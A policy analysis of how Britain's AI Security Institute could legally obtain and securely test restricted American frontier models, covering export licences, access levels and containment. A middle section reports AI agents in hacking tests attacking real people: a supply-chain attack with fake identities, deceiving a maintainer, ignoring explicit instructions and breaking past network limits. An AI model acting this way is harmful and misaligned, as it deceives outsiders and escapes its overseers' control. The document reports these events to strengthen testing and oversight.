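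The governments would also have to settle the terms before anyone built the model. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and November 2026, so a negotiation as long as the one over AUKUS would outlast many generations of models. Even fast licensing would cause delays. The State Department's average licensing time of 16.6 days is more than half of the 30 days that developers can give the American government under the June executive order, and AISI's November test of GPT-6.2 Astra took only four days. Advance approval avoids this delay if it covers a category of models and a named institute, as the AUKUS exemption covers categories of weapons technology and authorised users.

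The laboratory at Eglin is a precedent for letting an ally work with technology it does not hold. This arrangement may suit a tester better than an air force. Britain expects to fly the F-35 until 2069, according to the National Audit Office's *The UK's F-35 capability* (2025), so it needs American goodwill for decades, whereas AISI needs access only until it has finished its test. On the other hand, the staff at Eglin mainly adapt the aircraft to British needs, while AISI is looking for dangers that the developer has overlooked and may need to see parts of the system that an ordinary user does not.

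## How much access does a tester need, and can that access be kept secure?

A tester who only asks a model questions learns less than one who can retrain it or read its weights, but she has less opportunity to steal or damage it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, the tester sees only the model's output. With grey-box access, she can see or change some of its internal workings, and with white-box access, she can see all of them, including the weights. AISI's published hacking tests seem to have needed little more than black-box access to models with their safeguards switched off.

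### What can a tester establish at each level?

A tester who sends prompts and reads the answers, as a customer does, can show that a model's safeguards fail by getting a single forbidden answer. According to a British government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system the institute had tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. But a tester who finds no bypass has not shown that none exists, since she can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts.

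Capability tests have a similar limitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success sets a lower bound on what the model can do. A failure is harder to interpret, because the tester may have given the model poor tools or instructions.

Some testers also receive the model's full chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Customers often see only a summary. The full version can help a tester judge whether a model overlooked a rule or justified breaking it. It would probably also help a rival train a copy on the model's output.

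For capability tests without safeguards, the developer can supply a version that it never trained to refuse, or let the tester switch off the classifiers. AISI can switch them off as a "trusted testing partner". Neither option reveals more about how the model works, but both increase the risk of misuse, because someone who stole the tester's password would get a hacking tool that ordinary customers can't buy.

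Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples that the tester chooses. It can bring out abilities that prompts alone do not, and it shows how easily someone could train away the model's refusals. Researchers cited by Hurel and colleagues efficiently removed the refusals of Meta's Llama 2 this way. But a malicious tester, or a thief using a tester's account, could train in a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input triggers it. A developer can limit the damage by letting the tester fine-tune only a copy that customers never use.

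Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. Researchers study them for information that does not appear in the model's output, such as whether it has recognised that it is being tested. Detecting this is becoming more important. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of part of a recent investigation because the model recognised simulations too often for the results to be reliable. Activations may help with this problem, though they can also reveal parts of the model's design.

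A tester who holds the weights can do all of this without asking the developer each time and repeat a test later on exactly the same version. But a thief who copies the weights keeps the model permanently and can remove its safeguards. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

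### How risky is each kind of access?

Hurel and colleagues rated these dangers in an "Access–Risk Matrix" for the defence think tank RUSI. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts in all, including some from AI companies, testing organisations and governments. Google, which has a stake in how much access outsiders get, funded the project.

The matrix covers seven risks:

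- theft of the model;
- capability reconstruction, in which someone learns enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model;
- manipulation of the model;
- bypassing its safeguards;
- accidental exposure of sensitive information;
- stolen credentials, such as passwords;
- access that continues after it should have ended.

An eighth column covers weaponisation, the harm that could result from the others. The report's summary counts six types of access, from prompts to computing infrastructure, although the matrix itself divides them into eight rows. A "high" rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without that type of access. "Medium" means that the access helps an attacker but is not the main route, and "low" means that it contributes only indirectly. These are some of the ratings:

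| Type of access | Theft | Manipulation | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |

The ratings are expert judgements, not measured rates, and many of the report's examples come from ordinary cybercrime. The ratings also group together very different kinds of access. The "high" rating for theft covers both activations and weights, but a tester who sees a few activations cannot use them to take the whole model. The report also gives a "high" rating to bypassing safeguards through prompts, but this is partly what a tester is there to do. The danger is that her method leaks before the developer has fixed the weakness.

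The matrix rates the risk of stolen credentials as medium for someone who can only send prompts. It has no separate row for models supplied without safeguards, which AISI uses in its hacking tests. A medium rating is probably too low for AISI's accounts, because a thief could use them to prompt a model without safeguards.

Hurel and colleagues recommend technical, procedural and contractual controls. The developer would handle the technical ones, such as requiring hardware security keys, making credentials expire automatically, and keeping weights in an environment from which nobody can export them. Developers and testers would share responsibility for most of the others, including running security checks on staff, reviewing session logs, setting rules for reporting vulnerabilities, and destroying data after a test.

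The report covers only private testing companies and independent researchers, so applying it to an allied government institute is an inference. Most of the risks carry over, since an attacker could use a password stolen from AISI just as easily as one stolen from a company. Unlike a small company, AISI can call on the NCSC and government vetting. But foreign spies also have more reason to target an institute that tests several developers' unreleased models.

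Some of the controls would also work badly for AISI. After its July incident, AISI searched about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It could not have done this if developers had required it to destroy its records after each test. Reviewing session logs could also show developers what AISI was asking.

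### Where should the test take place?

Government testers also need to keep their questions secret. A developer that obtained the questions could train a model on them, even by accident, and a good score would then mean little. The questions can also be dangerous. AISI (2024) tested whether models could provide expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology that might serve harmful purposes, and a list of such questions could show a weapon-maker which problems experts consider important. AISI has also argued that state-backed testers are uniquely able to build national security information into their tests. A question based on intelligence could reveal what the government knows.

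The matrix rates types of access, not locations, but the same concerns apply to three places where AISI might test a restricted model.

With remote access, the developer runs the model on its own servers and AISI connects from London. AISI can send prompts, test the model without its safeguards and, if the developer builds the tools, fine-tune it or read selected activations. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and the developer can end the access immediately.

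The main weakness is that the developer's computers have to process every question. In a hacking test they also process whatever the model finds on the practice network, so a 15-hour attack on Zero Energy could reveal much of its design. A contract could forbid the developer from reading or keeping this material, but AISI would have to trust the developer to comply. Another option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operator should not be able to read. Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves to protect weights from testers, and in principle enclaves could also keep testers' questions private from developers.

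AISI and Anthropic have already agreed on a simpler arrangement for the records of the July incident. A small number of researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts, while a larger group could read redacted versions. This limits how many people see the sensitive information but does not hide it from the developer.

Testers could travel to a secure room at a guarded site, work on computers that cannot send anything out, and leave without a copy, much as British staff work on F-35 data in Florida. This arrangement could safely give them deeper access, including to the model's activations and perhaps its weights.

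How well the room protects her questions depends on who runs it. If the developer's staff manage the computers, her questions are little safer than with remote access. At an American government site, the developer could deliver the model and leave, but American officials might then see the questions. Britain could accept that for a question based on intelligence the two countries already share, but might not for one that exposed a weakness in a British system. AISI would also have to rebuild its cyber range inside the room, and a few visitors could not run as many tests as the whole institute can from London.

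If AISI held a copy of the model's weights in London, it could run any test, keep its questions secret from both the developer and the Americans, and keep testing if the developer cut its connection. But it would have to pay for the computers to run the model, protect the weights from foreign intelligence services, and get a new copy whenever the developer produced a new checkpoint. The developer could not be sure that AISI had deleted the old copies.

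For most tests, the extra secrecy of a local copy is not worth the risk to the weights. Remote access is enough for tests of hacking and safeguards, which make up most of AISI's published work on restricted models. A room run by the American government would suit the smaller number of tests that use classified questions or require looking inside the model.

### What happened in AISI's July test?

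These precautions mostly guard against people, but in July 2026 the AI agents being tested caused an incident. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents went outside their task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI discovered this on 28 July and disclosed it on 4 August.

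In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack by trying to plant malicious code in software that other people use. It submitted the code to an open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When an outsider warned the maintainer, the agent used another fake account to try to discredit the warning, SC Media reported. The maintainer rejected the code.

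AISI found no real-world harm, though it acknowledged that some of the agents' actions had limited effects. The agent still tried to deceive real people, who had to spend time dealing with it. AISI also said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

The agents reached the internet without breaking out of their sandbox, the isolated machines on which AISI ran them, because AISI had deliberately given them open access so that they could download tools. AISI had also not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt is only part of the explanation.

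AISI caught the behaviour through general network monitoring. It had no system for watching the agents as they worked, which helps explain why the activity went unnoticed for three days. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

American developers had similar failures. That same month, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had got past network restrictions and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It later raised the number of compromised services to four, according to *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026). Anthropic found four incidents in hacking tests built by one of its partners. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Keeping tests inside the United States would therefore not have solved the problem.

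### What did the investigation find?

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which AISI published on 23 October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the attack in a simulation with no internet connection. They stopped Mythos 5 as it was about to submit the malicious code and edited the summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it whether an attack would be acceptable.

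After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would cause harm and was outside the task. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 additions. When they then added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 often justified its attack by concluding that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it found a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning".

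Other models had the same problem to a lesser extent. Six of the seven in this part of the study often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which may have done better partly because it suspected a test. If so, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would behave outside a test.

The seven models included Mythos 5.1, so AISI eventually got the model that Anthropic had withheld before launch. The researchers could read each model's full chain of thought and had the hacking classifiers switched off, but they still could not explain why Mythos 5's answers and actions diverged. They wrote that they would need detailed information about its training, which a tester would not get from the weights alone. Developers have reason to guard this information too, since the RUSI matrix rates training data as a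 high risk for capability reconstruction.

Anthropic did its own analysis and also judged the behaviour severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

### What did AISI change?

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that it could resume most of its testing that week. With support from the NCSC, it had made the three changes it promised in August:

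- It tightened its controls on internet access, which testers now have to justify instead of getting it by default.
- It introduced monitoring that watches a test as it runs and can flag or block an agent's actions.
- It reviewed the design of its tests and the systems they run on. In August it had promised extra checks that agents could solve each task by the intended route.

AISI described this as one phase of continuing work. Its hardest hacking tests were running again by November, when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

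The pause covered the September launches of GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.1. AISI's pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra therefore probably left out the riskiest hacking tasks, and AISI probably could not have run its full set of hacking tests on Mythos 5.1 even if Anthropic had provided the model. AISI could still use simulations, and on 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

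### Would security clearances have prevented it?

Security clearances would almost certainly not have prevented the July incident. A clearance reduces the chance that a tester will sell a model's weights to a foreign government or be careless with her password, but it does nothing to contain the model she is testing. AISI's account mentions no disloyal employee. The institute left internet access open, misconfigured some prompts and did not watch the agents live, all mistakes that trustworthy people can make.

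The RUSI report has a similar gap. Hurel and colleagues recognise that a model may misbehave without outside help, but they concentrate on attacks and accidents caused by people. Few of their controls would have stopped an agent that already had permission to use the internet.

A tester therefore needs technical limits on what the model can reach. AISI (2026) wrote in October that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published in November, gives similar guidance. It recommends limiting agents' permissions, using credentials that expire quickly, and rehearsing emergency shutdowns. It also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Mythos 5 disregarded an explicit instruction in some of AISI's simulations, which supports that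 warning.

The strongest limit is an air gap, meaning no connection to outside networks. Cybersecurity experts told Alspach that tests of the most capable hacking models may now need one. A secure room or a local copy could provide an air gap more easily than remote access, which requires at least a link to the developer. But a real attacker can download tools and look things up, so an isolated test may underestimate what the model could do. Testers could reduce this problem by loading common tools onto the isolated network beforehand.

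Containing a model can also conflict with keeping the test questions secret. A developer that can read a test as it runs might notice an attack on real people and shut the model off. If AISI hides the test from the developer, it has to do all the monitoring itself. Even a developer that can see the test might not help much. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's conclusion that one of its monitors would probably have missed the behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. AISI's monitors will have to judge a model by its actions, even when its explanation is plausible.

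## Could a sharing agreement let an allied institute test a restricted model?

A sharing agreement could let AISI test a restricted model, but only if the developer consented and the American government gave export permission faster than it normally issues licenses, because there would be little time.

Suppose an American developer plans to release a new model to American customers in 30 days. The Commerce Department has sent the developer an is-informed letter, worded like its June 2026 letter, requiring a licence before any foreign person gets access. The developer is willing to let AISI test the model and assumes, as Anthropic did in June, that remote access counts as an export. AISI wants to run a hacking test from London with the safeguards off. The test will last four days, like AISI's November test of GPT-6.2 Astra, and the developer wants a week afterwards to fix what AISI finds.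 AISI therefore needs permission by day 19.

An allied institute might get permission to test a restricted model through an individual licence, an existing exception for allied governments, a named list like Annex A, a standing exemption for approved institutes, or an agreement that admits cleared testers to a secure room. None of these would require the developer to share the model.

### Could the developer get a licence in time?

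The developer would have to apply, because the exporter must hold the licence. British ministers could only lobby for the application. BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* sets the deadlines, which run from the day the bureau registers an application:

- By day 9, BIS must approve the application, announce that it intends to refuse, ask for missing information or refer the case to other departments.
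- By day 39, those departments must recommend approval or refusal. BIS treats silence as no objection.
- By day 53, if the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides.
- By day 90, after two further rounds of appeal, the government must have settled the case or sent it to the President.

Even if every department agreed, BIS could lawfully answer nine days after the model's release. The time limit is also paused while BIS checks the recipient or asks a foreign government to promise to use the item properly. Britain could at least prepare that promise in advance, since AISI is part of the British government.

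These deadlines are maximums, and BIS can approve an application within nine days if the other departments have waived their review. But BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took an average of 62 days on each. The average was 38 days in 2023, so a typical licence would have come too late even then.

Being an ally does not seem to help much with export licensing. Licences to export chips to countries such as Canada, Japan and Britain took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Exporters surveyed for CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* reported waits far above the official average, though the sample leaned towards semiconductor companies. According to a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the loss of roughly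 20% of the Commerce Department's staff had contributed to major delays at BIS. The letter also cited reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely despite the 90-day limit.

An application for AISI might move faster than one for a shipment of chips, because British ministers could raise it with the Commerce Secretary. But it would face a presumption of denial if the letter relied on § 744.22, the rule on foreign military intelligence that Lutnick cited in June. That rule requires applicants to describe everything they know about how military intelligence would use the item. A developer applying on behalf of AISI would have no such use to describe, which is a good argument against denial.

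A licence, if granted, would suit AISI well. It would generally last four years. Unless BIS adds a condition, a licence to release technology to an organisation also covers the organisation's permanent foreign employees, so an Australian on AISI's permanent staff would not need her own. BIS can also approve an application as an emergency. An emergency licence expires by the end of the following month, which is long enough for a four-day test.

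The developer could try to save time by applying for a whole family of future models instead of one finished version. A licence covers whatever items, uses and recipients the application describes, which suggests that BIS could accept a broad description. But BIS may be unwilling to approve a model whose abilities nobody has measured, and it can revoke any licence without notice.

### Does the exception for allied governments survive an is-informed letter?

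BIS already lets exporters send many controlled items without a license to an agency of a "cooperating government" for official use, under the eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Britain is one of these governments, and the exception covers civilian agencies, so AISI would qualify.

If BIS had restricted the model through an ordinary entry on its control list, the developer might have been able to give it to AISI on day 1 without asking permission. The main doubt would be an exclusion for "cybersecurity items", a defined group of listed products, because officials might try to classify a model capable of hacking as one of them.

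But the exception does not override a letter like the one in June. Licence exceptions generally lift requirements that come from the control list. When a requirement comes from a rule about dangerous uses or users, BIS tells exporters to check that rule for the exceptions that still apply. The text of § 744.22 published by BIS allows only one exception, whether the requirement comes from a letter or from the rule's general ban.

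It preserves the exception for the American government's own work. A US agency may export an item for its official use, or to carry out a programme with foreign governments that is "authorized by law" and under presidential control. AISI could benefit only if an American agency such as CAISI gave it access as part of a joint programme. CAISI could not forward the model on the developer's behalf, because the exception does not apply when an agency acts as a "transmittal agent" for a private party.

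Another part of § 740.11 lets a company export an item to support a cooperative programme with a foreign government if the company has a contract with the responsible American agency and written authorisation from that agency's head or a delegate. This exception would suit the developer better, but § 744.22 does not preserve it.

Commerce might also dispute the remaining exception. Lutnick's June letter required an "individually-validated license", as News Times reported, and relied partly on the separate statute on emerging technologies. Commerce could argue that the statute allowed it to demand a licence with no exceptions. The developer could reply that a letter cannot repeal a published regulation, but it would risk penalties if a court disagreed. It could instead ask BIS for an advisory opinion, but BIS has 30 days to answer, so the developer might release the model before knowing whether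 AISI could test it.

Replacing letters with a public rule would not necessarily solve this problem. Mayer Brown suggests using a holding category for the most capable models. Under *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions* in the eCFR, items in that category are eligible only for the exception for American agencies, unless BIS writes a special exception for the item. British officials who wanted clear public rules would therefore also need to ask for a special exception.

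### Could the Commerce Secretary put AISI on a list?

The quickest solution would be for the Commerce Secretary to name AISI in a letter, as Lutnick did for the organisations in Annex A without needing a new law. Is-informed letters do not need formal approval from other departments, so a letter loosening one presumably does not either.

Lutnick issued his list 14 days after the June order. At the same speed, AISI would have permission on day 14, five days before the deadline. Before issuing the list, he evaluated "diversion risks" and decided the safeguards were adequate, according to Axios. AISI could prepare for a similar review by documenting who would use the model, how it protects their accounts and how it contains the agents it tests.

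A list places few limits on how AISI may test. With the licence requirement gone, AISI and the developer could agree between themselves on remote access, safeguards and fine-tuning.

The main weakness is that AISI would depend on the goodwill of one official, who could remove it from the list as easily as he added it. The June list also covered only Mythos 5, so AISI would need another letter for the next restricted model.

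### What would a standing exemption have to include?

AISI would need approval only once under a standing exemption, which would then cover each new model automatically. The AUKUS exemption already lets authorised users share weapons technology without seeking approval each time, unless the technology is on a list of exclusions. BIS could add a similar exception for AI testing to its regulations without asking Congress.

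A sharing agreement would have a partial precedent in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. The July 2026 text of § 740.2 still mentions the rule's control on model weights and an exception for organisations headquartered in listed countries. This supports Mayer Brown's account that the Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule but did not rescind it. The exception shows that BIS can define eligible recipients by where they are based, though it was not designed for government testers.

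A useful exemption for AISI would need at least four provisions. These are inferences from the AUKUS exemption and the export rules, not terms that either government has proposed:

- It would name the approved institutes and set security standards for them.
- It would cover any model that an American developer intends to release, so that nobody had to apply again for each version.
- It would allow remote testing with the safeguards off but exclude the weights, since most of AISI's tests do not require them.
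- It would amend § 744.22 to preserve the exemption when BIS sends an is-informed letter.

The last provision is easy to overlook, but without it AISI's exemption would work for ordinary controls and fail under an order like the one in June.

An exemption in BIS's regulations would still be fragile, because BIS can suspend or revoke any licence exception without notice. The Commerce Secretary could also write a letter under the statute on emerging technologies without invoking § 744.22. Congress could prevent both by putting the exemption in a statute, but that could take years. In the hypothetical case, an exemption would help only if it already existed on day 1.

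### Could cleared testers use a secure room?

The two governments could instead agree to let British testers from AISI work on the model in a secure room in the United States. The developer would deliver the model to a site run by CAISI or another American agency. The testers would get closer access to the model but could run fewer tests than from London.

A clearance would let a British tester into the room, but showing her controlled technology there would still be a deemed export, so the governments would need a licence or an exception.

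A sharing agreement might be able to use the exception for American agencies, the only one that § 744.22 preserves. CAISI would receive the model for its own official testing, then give AISI's staff access as part of a joint programme. Because CAISI would also be testing the model, it would not be a mere transmittal agent. BIS would have to accept that the programme was authorised by law. It has accepted this for Space Act Agreements, the contracts through which NASA works with outside partners, and could do the same for an agreement between CAISI and AISI.

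This design is an inference from the wording of the rules, and neither government appears to have tried it. It probably would not require a new statute. Its main legal weakness is that Commerce could still issue an order on another basis. The developer would also have to let CAISI show the model to foreigners, which the developer's existing agreement with CAISI might not allow.

If the room and a cleared British team already existed, testing could start almost at once. Otherwise 30 days would be too short, since the governments would have to prepare the site, vet the visitors and exchange security assurances. The United States could end the arrangement by refusing entry. A good agreement would require it to give written reasons and some notice, so British officials would at least know they were about to lose access.

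### How do the five routes compare?

The developer must consent in every case, so the table lists only the other approvals.

| Route | Who must approve | Is a new law needed? | What the tester could do | How the United States could end it | Ready by day 19? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual licence | BIS, usually after other departments review the application | No | Any testing that the licence covers | BIS revokes the licence without notice | Possibly, but most licences take far longer |
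| Existing exception for allied governments | Nobody, if the exception applies | No | Use the model officially in Britain | A letter like the June one blocks it immediately | No |
| Named list | The Commerce Secretary | No | Any testing the developer allows | The Secretary removes AISI from the list | Yes, if the Secretary is willing |
| Standing exemption | BIS for a regulation; Congress and the President for a statute | Only for the stronger version | Any testing the exemption covers, without a new application | BIS can suspend a regulation without notice; repealing a statute takes Congress | Only if it already exists |
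| Secure room | Both governments | Probably not | Inspect the model closely and ask classified questions | American officials refuse entry | Only if it already exists |

In an emergency, British officials should probably ask for a place on the list, because one person can grant it quickly. A standing exemption would be better for regular testing, because AISI could keep using its own tools in London and developers would know before finishing a model that they could share it. The secure room would be worth its cost mainly for tests that use secrets or require access to the weights.

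Even the strongest version of a sharing agreement would leave the American government able to stop a test. But under a statute, officials would have to seek a change in the law, whereas the Commerce Secretary can edit a list quickly.

### How much time is left if American agencies test first?

Export permission would not help AISI much if the institute had to wait for American testers to finish. The June executive order lets a developer give the US government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners, so in the hypothetical case American agencies could use the entire period.

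If they finish on day 14, AISI can run its four-day test and leave the developer 12 days to respond, more than the week it wanted. If they finish on day 19, the developer has exactly a week. If they finish on day 25, the developer has only one day after the test to fix a problem. If they use all 30 days, AISI cannot test the model before release unless the developer postpones it.

These figures assume that officials process AISI's export permission during the American tests. If they waited for the results and then took 14 days to approve AISI, the time Lutnick took to issue his list, the American agencies would have to finish testing by day 5.

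If AISI had permission on day 1, it could test in parallel with CAISI for 23 days and still leave the developer a week. It could repeat an ambiguous test, examine a later checkpoint or check whether a fix had worked. CAISI could also tell AISI about a surprising result while both still had access, so that AISI could try to reproduce it.

Stan reported that the White House wanted to test first so that it could secure American systems before sharing models with partners. That is a stronger reason to delay giving a model to thousands of foreign customers than to delay a test by one government institute. AISI would not use the model to run British infrastructure, and it could report any weakness in American software to CAISI immediately. A British tester might still discover an attack before American agencies had protected themselves against it, but the governments could reduce this risk by giving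 American testers a head start of a few days. In the hypothetical case, a five-day head start would still leave AISI 18 days to test.

American testers may also need an allied institute's help. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, estimates that CAISI has roughly 30 staff and spends about a tenth as much as AISI. The government can do more than these figures suggest, because other American agencies test models too. But if several developers finished models in the same month, a small institute that insisted on testing first could delay everyone else.

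Parallel testing would require the developer to provide computing power and technical support to two teams at once. The institutes could reduce this burden by dividing the work. For example, CAISI could run the classified tests while AISI ran its cyber ranges, and they could exchange results in time for the developer to act on them.

### What can a security agreement cover?

The 1961 security agreement between Britain and the United States could help with some of this work, because governments own many of the secrets involved in testing. For example, if CAISI had a classified set of questions based on real weaknesses in American power stations, the US government would own the questions and could disclose them to Britain. The agreement would then oblige Britain to protect them. The same applies to CAISI's classified findings, and British officials could share their own secret questions with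 CAISI.

The developer's model is different because the US government does not own it and, in the hypothetical case, it is not classified. An American official can make a foreign disclosure decision about the power-station questions, but cannot use it to give AISI a private company's model. The security agreement also does not bind the developer, which has not signed it.

AISI would therefore need separate permissions for the secrets and for the model, and could easily get one without the other. If officials shared the finding that the model could shut down a power station, but AISI didn't have the model, it could warn British operators but couldn't check the finding. If AISI received the model without the finding, it could run any test it liked but might not think to try that attack.

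The arrangement would work much better if the developer joined it. A three-way agreement could set out which versions of the model the developer would provide, what the testers could do with them, and who could see the results. Britain would promise to protect the developer's trade secrets as well as American government secrets, and the developer would promise not to read the governments' test questions or train on them. This proposal is again an inference from how governments and contractors share weapons technology. A defence contractor usually accepts security rules because the government pays for the work, but a developer that mainly sells to the public might want something else in return, such as a single set of tests that both governments accept.

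### What have others proposed?

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a more radical way to involve companies. The United States and its allies would form a public-private partnership to train the most advanced models together at facilities with extensive security. The partnership would start with a pilot project and eventually absorb the remaining private projects.

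If the governments owned or controlled these models, they could share them under security agreements, much as they share weapons technology. AISI would then be testing a project in which Britain had a stake, instead of relying on a foreign company's voluntary cooperation. But the companies would have to give up control of their most valuable products, and Belfield accepts that such institutions may take years or decades to build. AISI needs access sooner, because companies are releasing models every few months.

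At a Washington briefing for Five Eyes officials in April 2026, OpenAI reportedly made a smaller proposal. It would offer a safeguarded model to the public and a more permissive version to vetted governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI Reportedly Pitched Five Eyes Officials on a Two-Track AI Access Model* summarises the Axios report, which relied on unnamed sources.

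A more permissive version is roughly what AISI needs for its hacking tests, and vetting users in advance would save time. However, the reported aim was to help governments defend their networks, which they could do after the model's release. The scheme also would not have protected those governments from an American order. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to vetted partners in June, but the Commerce Department still cut off the foreign partners.

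To address that danger, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey recommend that Britain negotiate access guarantees with other governments and stop relying on commercial contracts, according to the university's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026). They are mainly concerned with the AI that protects critical infrastructure, but their reasoning also applies to testing. In June, Anthropic could not keep its promises to foreign customers after its own government forbade it to.

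A guarantee from the American government would have helped in June and again in September, when the White House asked developers to make AISI wait. It would not have helped if Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 for its own reasons, because it would not require a company to share its model. Britain would also need the developer's agreement.

Woodward and Rogoyski also suggest why the United States might offer such a guarantee. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, partly because the Americans might deny it GPS, and unexplained restrictions on AI could push allies towards similar projects. The warning is fair, but it gives Britain only modest bargaining power, because Woodward and Rogoyski also think Britain would find it all but impossible to compete directly with the United States and China in AI, and American officials presumably know this.

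Rasser's proposal describes procedure in the most detail. He wants Congress to create an independent agency, built on CAISI, that would review each leading model for 30 days before release, largely in parallel with the developer's own testing. In an emergency, the agency could investigate for 72 hours and then impose a temporary order, which would lapse unless the agency published a written justification within 30 days. The agency would also have a secure computing facility for classified work, though Rasser does not propose opening it to allied testers.

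These rules would make American restrictions more predictable. But a temporary order could still last all 30 days of the hypothetical case, and AISI would miss its chance to test. Rasser proposes that allies first recognise each other's security evaluations, then agree on common test standards, and align their export controls only in the long term. But AISI needs the export permission first. Until then, recognising each other's evaluations would mostly mean Britain accepting American results on models its own testers had not seen.

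## Which legal barriers would such an agreement leave in place?

If Britain and the United States signed an agreement letting cleared AISI testers examine restricted models, the American government would no longer block their access. The developer could still refuse, because it owns the model and would not be a party to the agreement.

### Can Britain make a developer cooperate?

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on 18 November, lists the "lack of statutory powers for model access" among ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. It lists the lack of power to stop a release as a separate gap. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a member of the House of Lords complained in June that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before launch and that Anthropic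 had released the model anyway. Anthropic says only that AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak. Even if the peer was right, an access law would not have stopped the release, because AISI already had access.

British ministers have repeatedly considered legislation without committing to it. Peter Kyle, a former technology secretary, once promised a law requiring developers to release their safety data, according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called for a regulator that could compel access to models, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that month that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. He added that AISI already received recent models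 from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). This early access became a weaker argument for the voluntary system in September, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

On 12 October the government announced that it would explore adding protections against AI risks to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which concerns essential services such as hospitals and utilities (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Later that month, Smith (2026) wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that a new government clause for the bill would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that did not comply. Smith criticises the clause, so this may be a broad reading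 of it.

The clause would apply to developers as suppliers. If a British energy company used an American model, the model and its developer could both come under the bill. The clause is a poor fit for pre-deployment testing because no energy company relies on a model that its developer has not released. Ministers might be able to demand an unreleased model only if an earlier product had brought the developer under the bill.

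Smith expected Parliament to debate the clause on 26 October. The Commons committee approved its report two weeks later and still counted access to models as a gap, so either the clause was not yet law or the committee thought it inadequate. On 6 December, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He argued that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it regulated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He could still support the clause without contradicting himself, because a power to test a worrying model is much narrower than a duty to test every model.

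Some evidence supports Reynolds's concern. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States. In the EU, which has a detailed AI law, the figure was 11%. But Britain has no law on frontier AI, so such a law cannot explain the delayed or withheld releases there.

Ministers could also pressure developers indirectly. In September they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). A developer that feared losing British customers would have a reason to let AISI test its model, but the threat would have little effect if the developer planned to offer that model only to Americans.

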